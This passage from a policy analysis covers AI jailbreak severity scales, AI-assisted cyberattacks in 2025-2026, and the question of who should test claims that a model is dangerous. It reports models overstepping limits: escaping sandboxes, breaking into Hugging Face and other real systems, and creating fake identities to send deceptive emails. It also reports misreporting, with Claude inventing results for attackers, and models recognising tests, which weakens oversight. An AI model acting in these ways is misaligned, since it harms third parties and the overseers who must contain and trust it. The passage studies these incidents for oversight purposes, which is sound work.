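Anthropic drafted its scale within weeks of a dispute in which it had argued that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Under the draft, any finding scores zero if other models can do the same thing. The partners Anthropic named, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell AI models, and none of them would gain from a scale that often led to models going offline.

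The scale seems to be more than a one-sided defence of the developer. Its drafters included Amazon, which had first raised the alarm and so represented the other side of the argument. The rule against lowering a level also limits what a developer can do with a result it dislikes, although the developer still has considerable discretion when it sets the initial scores.

CNAS had independently proposed a similar design four days before Anthropic first outlined its own. It would judge a jailbreak by its universality, its depth (whether it works for one question, a conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent), what it unlocks, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Like Anthropic, CNAS puts capabilities that are already available at the low end of the scale. The main difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other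 companies' models and assess the risk, so that no company scores jailbreaks of its own models.

Outside testers have a similar complaint about how developers handle jailbreak reports. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has good contacts at most of the large developers. He reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. According to Gleave and his co-authors, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. A common severity scale would let both sides argue in the same terms, but a developer could still score every finding low.

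For jailbreaks that score as most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic has promised to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It set no deadline for less severe jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it has invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

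The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls Anthropic's announcement of 30 June probably one of the year's more consequential posts on AI safety, mainly because of the dispute around it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes.

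The Forum's backing matters because its members include most of the leading American developers. In June its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company behind Grok, one of the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply, is not a member, and neither are the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. A proposal from the Forum doesn't commit its members to use the scale, let alone to accept an outsider's score.

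As of early December 2026, no government is known to have adopted either scale. The White House has announced its own framework for evaluating what frontier models can do, but it is not releasing the document, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A developer that hears from officials about a jailbreak may therefore not know whether they are comparing its model with rival models from last month, with the tools available in 2021, or with nothing.

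## What real attacks and accidents show

Laboratory tests and severity scales estimate what attackers could do with a model. Real attacks show which tools attackers choose and how well they do against active defenders, who are absent from the UK AISI's practice networks.

A real attack is a reason to restrict a particular model only if someone can trace the harm to that model. An investigator has to establish that the attacker used AI, which model they used, and how much less they would have achieved without it. The last step is usually the hardest, because nobody can watch the same attacker try again with a different tool.

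The known cases are also a skewed sample. A developer can read an attacker's prompts to a model it hosts, but not prompts to a downloaded model running on a private server. Investigators therefore learn most about attackers who used a hosted model or were careless.

### Anthropic's account of an AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a spying operation that the company had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers persuaded Claude that they were a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation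 by itself, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary of Anthropic's findings. Some of the break-ins succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), and Anthropic banned the accounts.

Anthropic could identify the model with certainty because it had the attackers' conversations. Nobody else had them, and some security researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont, quoted in BleepingComputer, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other companies look for the same intruders.

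The figure of 80 to 90% also doesn't measure how important Claude's work was to the attacks. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, records that human operators split the attacks into separate tasks for Claude. If a break-in takes 100 steps and the model performs 90, a person may still have made the ten decisions that mattered, and ordinary hacking software could perhaps have done many of the 90. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its work. Anthropic's account is good evidence that a state-backed group used Claude in real break-ins, but it doesn't establish how many would have failed without Claude.

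Tentler's doubt about Anthropic's account looks weaker a year later, because other attackers have since done similar work with cheaper models. An attacker who lost access to Claude today could therefore switch to one of those models.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about AI agents that attack organisations' internet-facing systems. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agentic frameworks, programs that direct one or more AI agents through an attack with little human help. Security testers had built these frameworks to find weaknesses in systems they were hired to examine. The NCSC was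 most concerned about ARTEX, which its developers had released as free software in July.

The NCSC found that the agents worked faster than people, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good ordinary security could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. A quieter framework might escape notice, so the attacks the agency has seen may not be typical.

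*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and some of the increase may be due to the company getting better at recognising them. The NCSC, which has no product to sell, reported the same trend.

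The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that such campaigns had hit government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. It did not name the culprits or the American agencies they had targeted, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the bureau's description of the change. But people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI did not say how many incidents there had been, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The warning is a good reason for a hospital to check its defences, but it cannot show how much of the year's hacking was due to AI.

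Japan has published the most detailed numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The Commission's *Recent Trends in Personal Data Leaks from Unauthorised Access* (2026, in Japanese) gives monthly totals for leaks caused by unauthorised access. The last column shows daily averages calculated from those totals.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
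|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The commission received 2,094 reports in those six and a half months, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) puts the number of leaked personal records at 260 million. Because this is more than twice Japan's population, many people must appear in the records more than once.

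The fivefold jump in reports in October may not mean that attacks rose fivefold. If a company stores its customers' data with a contractor, both may report the same break-in. At September's pace, those 16 days would have brought about 160 reports, so roughly 670 were extra. Two attacks on service providers, each affecting 335 client companies, would account for all of them. A month later, a single attack on the Japanese firm Plaid led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026).

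The Japanese totals also don't record which tools the attackers used. Nippon.com's staff write that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI. That is plausible given what the British and American agencies saw in the same weeks, but it is an inference from timing. This evidence isn't enough to attribute any share of the 830 reports to AI, let alone to Claude or GPT.

### Which models the attackers used

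Investigators have identified the models in a few cases, mostly because the attackers made mistakes. From 17 October, a group that CrowdStrike links to China and calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. The group's server was intermittently open to the internet, which let CrowdStrike recover the transcripts of the group's agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names one model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and mentions "another commercial LLM". That second model has still not been publicly identified, as Trent (2026) points out in *ARTEX at Scale*, even though CrowdStrike had the attackers' own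 records.

The damage is uncertain too. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, roughly 140 organisations, were confirmed or probable victims. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike had confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine. Both figures can be right, since intruders may break in and then do nothing further, or nothing that anyone has found. The increase in speed is clearer. A CrowdStrike executive said that human attackers typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

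Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, the security engineer Julien Vehent (2026) writes that the attackers relied mainly on a small DeepSeek model, with help from the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and from Grok 4.6, and that they exploited kinds of flaws that testers have reported for twenty years. Vehent argues that a company can cut off an attacker only "while the attacker chooses to be a customer". Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts, but an attacker who runs downloaded weights doesn't need an account.

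The NCSC likewise attributed the low cost of the attacks to frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models, which run on a developer's computers, without the developer's permission. A developer can counter them by checking its customers' identities and watching for unusual use. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to restrict hosted models.

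Withdrawing Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra would have prevented almost none of the loss from the attacks that ran on DeepSeek, so r, the share of the loss that a restriction prevents in the earlier formula, was close to zero. Withdrawing the attack framework, ARTEX, did not achieve much either. It disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but the program clearly kept spreading.

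Attackers may have chosen DeepSeek because it was cheap and good enough, or because better models refused to help them and those models' developers were watching. If the second explanation is right, removing the safeguards on frontier models would give the same attackers a stronger tool. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the safeguards are pointless. GTG-1002's choice of Claude in 2025 at least shows that a capable group will use a leading model when it can get one.

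These attacks also don't show what the same attackers would do with a frontier model. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the UK AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC's post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urges organisations to reconsider their risks. The autumn attackers used middling models to break into badly defended systems, so well-defended organisations may not yet have faced attacks that use the most capable models.

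### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A flaw can justify emergency action before it has done much harm. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two flaws together known as PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker take over a server without a password, and both were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). Researchers had found them with the help of AI. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

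The researchers and PHP's maintainers had planned to announce the flaws and the fixes together, but details leaked early. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that governments urged everyone to install the fixes immediately. Government agencies and media organisations were among those that took websites offline. Popular AI (2026) stresses in *PHP2Shell* that they did so as a precaution, and that the outages don't show that anyone had hacked those sites.

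Reports of the PHP2Shell attacks seem to conflict, probably because many people were trying the flaws but few were succeeding. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that "mass activity" began soon after the patches were released. Yet by 26 October the only reported successes were against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, which SC Media UK covered under the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Alspach notes that watchTowr, the security firm that saw the early attempts, did not establish how many organisations the attackers had broken into.

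The lack of mass break-ins could mean that the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared, or that the repairs and shutdowns worked. Someone who waited for a count of victims before acting could not have known which was true until it was too late to act.

The case is better evidence about AI than most test results, because the software was real, the flaws had survived for years, and the maintainers considered them serious enough to issue emergency repairs. It doesn't show that criminals were using frontier models to find such flaws. If anything, it supports giving trusted defenders early access, because a rule that kept capable models from everybody might have left the flaws for an attacker to find later. The four days of attacks before the repairs show how small the defenders' lead can be.

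### Models that went outside their limits

Harm from an accident is much easier to trace to a model, because the developer knows which model it was running. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though no criminal had asked them to. The incident was one reason OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and it also prompted bills in Congress.

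A second incident followed within weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI writes that a research model gained limited access to the internet, and that it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The model was not yet on sale, so the pause restricted OpenAI's own research. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. If staff order a halt, a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds.

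The second incident apparently did little harm, but it showed that the barriers around a frontier model had failed again after OpenAI had already stopped work once to improve safety. To justify an eleven-day pause, the company needed only a reasonable suspicion that the next model to escape might do more harm, and a repair it could make in that time. It did not need proof of a coming disaster.

These accidents are strong evidence that OpenAI's containment was inadequate. They are weaker evidence of how often its models try to get past their limits, because the company has not published how many comparable runs had no incident. Two escapes in a thousand runs would be worrying, but far less so than two in twenty. Outsiders also cannot compare OpenAI with a developer that has reported no such accident, because that developer may have safer models or may have failed to notice an escape. Most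 of what outsiders know about OpenAI's incidents comes from OpenAI, which is one reason some outsiders want independent reviews of developers' risk reports.

Pausing a model removes the danger of its escape for as long as the pause lasts. The availability of substitutes therefore doesn't weaken the case for a restriction here, although it does after ordinary hacking.

### When a model suspects a test

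A model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic ran its models through scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the new Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic concedes makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

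The UK AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment.

Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 100 test scenarios. If it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, those results rule out, with 95% confidence, a misconduct rate above about 3%. Now suppose it suspects a test in 96 of the scenarios and always behaves well when it does. Only the other four show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, and four clean results rule out only a rate above about 53%. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of real situations would still have about a 41% chance of passing.

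That is the worst case. A model that mentions a possible test may not believe it is being tested, and one that does believe it may act no differently. Testers can compare the model's behavior in scenarios where it voiced suspicion with its behavior in the rest, but because it voiced suspicion in 96% of them, they would need a great many scenarios. They can also make the scenarios more realistic, but the next model may be better at spotting the artificial details.

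Misconduct in a test is informative even when the model suspects that it is being watched. If it breaks out of its sandbox anyway, testers have little reason to expect it to behave better in private. A model might also mistake a real company for part of a simulation and do something to it that it would not knowingly do to a real one. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's suspicion that it is being tested to make it behave well.

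### The absence of a catastrophe

None of these attacks or accidents was a catastrophe. That supports the sceptics, but how strongly depends on how long the dangerous models have existed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, eight months before the FBI's December warning. If models of that class caused one catastrophe a month on average, the chance of eight months without one would be about 1 in 3,000, so the record is strong evidence against that rate. If they caused one a year, the chance would be about 51%, and if they caused one a decade, 94%. Eight months is therefore too short to reliably distinguish a rate of one a year, which would be intolerable, from one a decade.

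Restrictions have also shaped the record. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and put filters on Fable 5, so the lack of a disaster can't show what would have happened if anyone could have used either model without safeguards. It is better evidence about older open models, which people have been able to run without a developer's safeguards for longer. People have done plenty of damage with those models, mostly by attacking familiar weaknesses faster, but the lack of a disaster is some evidence against the direst predictions about models at that level.

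Harm also takes time to come to light. ARTEX came out in July and attackers were using it by August, but the FBI did not issue its first alert about it until 13 November. On 3 November the NCSC warned of a coming surge in cyber incidents, when experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. A biological weapon would probably take longer still, because it requires months of laboratory work before there is anything to detect. An official who has to decide about a model in the week of its release, as in June, will have no record to show whether it causes real harm.

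## Who should test the claim, and with what access

An official in that position has to rely on tests, and therefore on whoever ran them. Amazon, Anthropic and CAISI all tested Fable 5 in June, and all three had a stake in the results. Amazon sells its own AI models, Anthropic was losing business, and CAISI is part of the department that ordered the shutdown. Only Anthropic has reported what CAISI thought of the safeguards.

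### Six possible assessors

The table compares these three with the UK AISI, the NSA and METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models mainly for their ability to work on their own and to speed up AI research.

| Assessor | Access | Main strength | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, including the weights and customers' requests | Knows how to get the most out of its model | Loses sales if the model goes offline, but may gain from making it sound powerful |
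| A partner or rival, such as Amazon | A customer's access, and sometimes early access to restricted models | Experienced security staff | May own part of the developer, compete with it, or both |
| CAISI | Versions with weaker safeguards, under voluntary agreements | Can compare several companies' models and use classified material | Answers to the Commerce Department |
| UK AISI | Versions without cyber safeguards, if the developer and US rules allow it | Practice networks and jailbreaks | Sells nothing, but serves a foreign government |
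| NSA | Covered models for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Knows how real intruders work | Defends American networks and spies on foreign ones |
| METR | Whatever the developer grants | Long tasks and automated AI research | Some staff have friends at AI companies |

The developer can see the most, but it can still overlook things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Only while gathering material to share with METR did the company notice that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, seven months old. METR had not yet found anything itself, but Anthropic rechecked its records because it was preparing them for an outside reader.

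A rival's report is a good reason to run a test, but it shouldn't settle the matter. Amazon's warning deserved more trust than most because Amazon had also invested in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown.

CAISI has agreements with at least five developers. It signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, the companies provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, and CAISI can test them in classified settings. Testing a version without safeguards shows the most a universal jailbreak could unlock. To judge a particular jailbreak, CAISI also needs the public version.

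The UK AISI has published more of its results than CAISI and doesn't answer to American officials. But Lutnick's letter made no exception for British testers, so the order hindered one of the few bodies that could have checked the reasons for it.

Testing also carries risks. In July the UK AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off their main cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). They created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. In Anthropic's four cases, an outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment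 and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security as well as the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anyone who receives a model without safeguards needs to be able to contain it, which rules out many otherwise capable testers.

The NSA knows more than the others about real attacks, and intelligence agencies had already tried a Mythos model on classified systems. But a model that finds unknown flaws is also useful to a spy agency, which may prefer to keep those flaws secret. The NSA publishes little, so outsiders can rarely check its judgement.

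### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had addressed part of this problem ten days before Lutnick's letter, in an executive order separate from the export controls. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. They also had to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting other officials.

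The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners.
3. Help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

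The order says that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is enough for most automated hacking tests. It would be too short for a trial like the one in which novices spent eight weeks in a biology laboratory, but the order asks for benchmarks of cyber ability only.

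The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the classified criteria, and that the public won't have the usual chance to comment on them. Some secrecy makes sense, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to answer them. But that reason doesn't apply to the threshold, which developers could know without seeing the questions.

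On 4 August officials showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies, but did not plan to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. According to Nolan's sources, the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The sources also said that several agencies share the review and want models as close to launch as possible.

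Testing a nearly finished model lets officials see the safeguards customers will get. But by then the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and a model can do harm in that time, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face. The framework reportedly limits employees' access during the review, which would reduce that risk for up to 30 days.

Nolan's sources also said the framework seems to leave out open-weight models. If so, officials will examine only releases that a developer could reverse, and nobody can reverse an open-weight release. Companies that publish weights complain instead that customers may prefer models that appear to have government approval.

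CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does stop them, the UK AISI could lose early access to American models.

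Conner calls the framework a de facto licensing system. Ropes & Gray had also predicted that companies might come to be expected to follow the voluntary rules. A developer that declines a review breaks no rule, but after June it knows that the government can use export controls instead. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a rival bill, wants a civilian agency in charge so that the public can question its decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should not have to take institutions on faith when they could have verifiable evidence.

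### What METR could and could not check

Until the audits required by state law begin, outside evaluators have only the access that developers choose to give them. METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much that access matters.

Before Mythos 5 came out in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an API, a connection that lets other programs use a model. Anthropic provided only a little additional information. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. The test did not address the hacking dispute. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access, scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final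 text.

On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this claim by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

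For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal version of that report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

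The reviewers' main reason for agreeing will therefore weaken as the models improve. Their access was also narrow. Someone who reads only a company's report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but not whether the company described its tests accurately or left out an inconvenient result.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review. It did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. These reviews are evidence that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, but they are weaker evidence that a veto is harmless, because outsiders would not see a review that a company had blocked.

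The terms changed on 15 October, too late for that review. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the new arrangement. It gives six METR staff work computers, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis (Akinai (2026), *Six METR staff get employee-level access at Anthropic*, in Japanese). In November, after another review with extensive access, METR was more critical of the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

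Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. SE Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. This is a fair objection to treating METR as a regulator, but METR's findings still deserve attention because several went against Anthropic despite those ties.

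### A procedure for checking a claim

Any of these assessors could follow the same procedure to check a claim that a model is dangerous:

1. Reproduce the finding. A second team follows the written instructions on the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched on.
2. Run the same task on baseline models, with equally good tools and the same number of attempts. The task should include hard targets as well as easy ones.
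3. Have experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them. The testers remove names and telltale formatting, and mix in some results that they already know to be harmless.
4. Measure how reliably the technique works, counting failures as well as successes.
5. Estimate the real-world effect. This means specifying who would use the technique, how much time it would save them, and what defenders could do in response.
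6. Publish the finding together with its uncertainty.
7. Allow the developer to reply. It should be able to correct mistakes and publish its objections, but not to edit the finding.

If nobody can reproduce the finding after a serious attempt, or if weaker models do just as well even on hard targets, the testers can skip the slower steps and publish that result.

Too few attempts can make the comparison misleading. Suppose a technique gets a working exploit from the disputed model in 30% of attempts and from an older one in 10%. If the testers try each model ten times, the older one will do at least as well about 19% of the time by luck, and they may conclude that the new model adds nothing. With 60 attempts each, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

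Agreement between graders can be misleading. If two graders each call 80% of the results harmless, they will agree on about 68% of them even if both are guessing independently (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An agreement rate of 70% would therefore be almost no evidence of how dangerous the results are.

The next table sets the June dispute against the procedure, using what the parties had made public by the time the models returned.

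| Step | June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the finding | Anthropic seems to have done so. The government has not said whether it did so before sending the letter. |
| Test baseline models | Anthropic reproduced the exploit on eight other models, but used only easy flaws. |
| Grade blind | Nobody reported doing this. Moussouris, the one known outside reader of Amazon's report, knew which models it covered, and Anthropic had chosen her. |
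| Measure reliability | Anthropic published no number of attempts for the original technique. It gave a success rate only for its repair. |
| Estimate the effect | Nobody published an estimate or a test on a hard target. |
| Publish with uncertainty | Anthropic published conclusions without its prompts or margins of error. Amazon and the government published neither their tests nor their results. |
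| Allow a reply | Anthropic had less than a day to argue with officials before the letter arrived, and the government gave it no formal way to contest the decision. |

Anthropic had done more of the procedure than anyone else, which is awkward because it also had the most to lose. But officials could have repeated its comparison themselves. The letter restricted only foreigners, so American testers could have kept working while the model was unavailable to the public.

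Dividing the work would reduce the effect of any one assessor's interests. The developer could supply the model and write the reply. CAISI could reproduce the finding and run the baselines, and the UK AISI could repeat some of the tests. The NSA could advise on how the technique would work against real networks, and experts with no connection to the developer or its rivals could grade the results. If the assessors still disagreed, officials would know which step they disagreed about.

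### When the evidence has to stay secret

A full report on a jailbreak would help attackers, because it would include the wording that worked and might describe unfixed flaws in the model. But if officials withhold the report, critics can't find its mistakes.

Usually only part of the evidence is dangerous to publish. Attackers gain little from knowing how many attempts the testers made, which baseline models they used or how often the experts agreed, and critics need these details most. In June even the technique was hardly secret, because Moussouris described it within days. Officials may have had other intelligence to protect, but that was no reason to withhold a test of Fable 5 on known flaws.

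When evidence really is dangerous, a government can let a few outside experts read it in confidence. METR's work at Anthropic is a commercial version of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to say that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

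Readers of that assessment know how much they are taking on trust, which is more than they knew about the government's case in June. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an honest, skilled reviewer with clearance could still reach a conclusion that another would dispute. It would be better to have at least two reviewers, from different institutions, and to publish any disagreement between them. The government should not be the only one deciding who gets clearance, because it could then choose only reviewers who already agree with it.

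Officials could also publish a summary, but an accurate summary can still mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader of the public version would not have guessed how close the company was to a factor of 2. Somebody who has read the original should therefore check the summary and be free to object in public.

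Delayed publication works well for software flaws, because the details are much less dangerous once people have installed the fix. Anthropic did this in April, when it published hashes of findings that it planned to release later. Evidence published after a delay can't inform the original decision, but officials who know that their evidence will come out in three months have good reason to be careful with it. Delayed publication works badly for biology, where instructions for making a virus may be as dangerous in ten years as they are today, so cleared reviewers are the better choice there.

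### The Paris Call

Governments and companies made some promises about outside testing and publication in the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), dated 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the Dutch government's posting of the same text, lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments include France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google, Meta and Amazon are not on the list.

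The signatories agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository for them. If developers did this, an assessor could look up a baseline model's results instead of retesting it during a dispute. But the text does not define "non-sensitive" or specify who decides what qualifies. Anthropic's redactions in November protected commercial secrets as well as safety, and a company could likewise withhold findings as "sensitive" for either reason.

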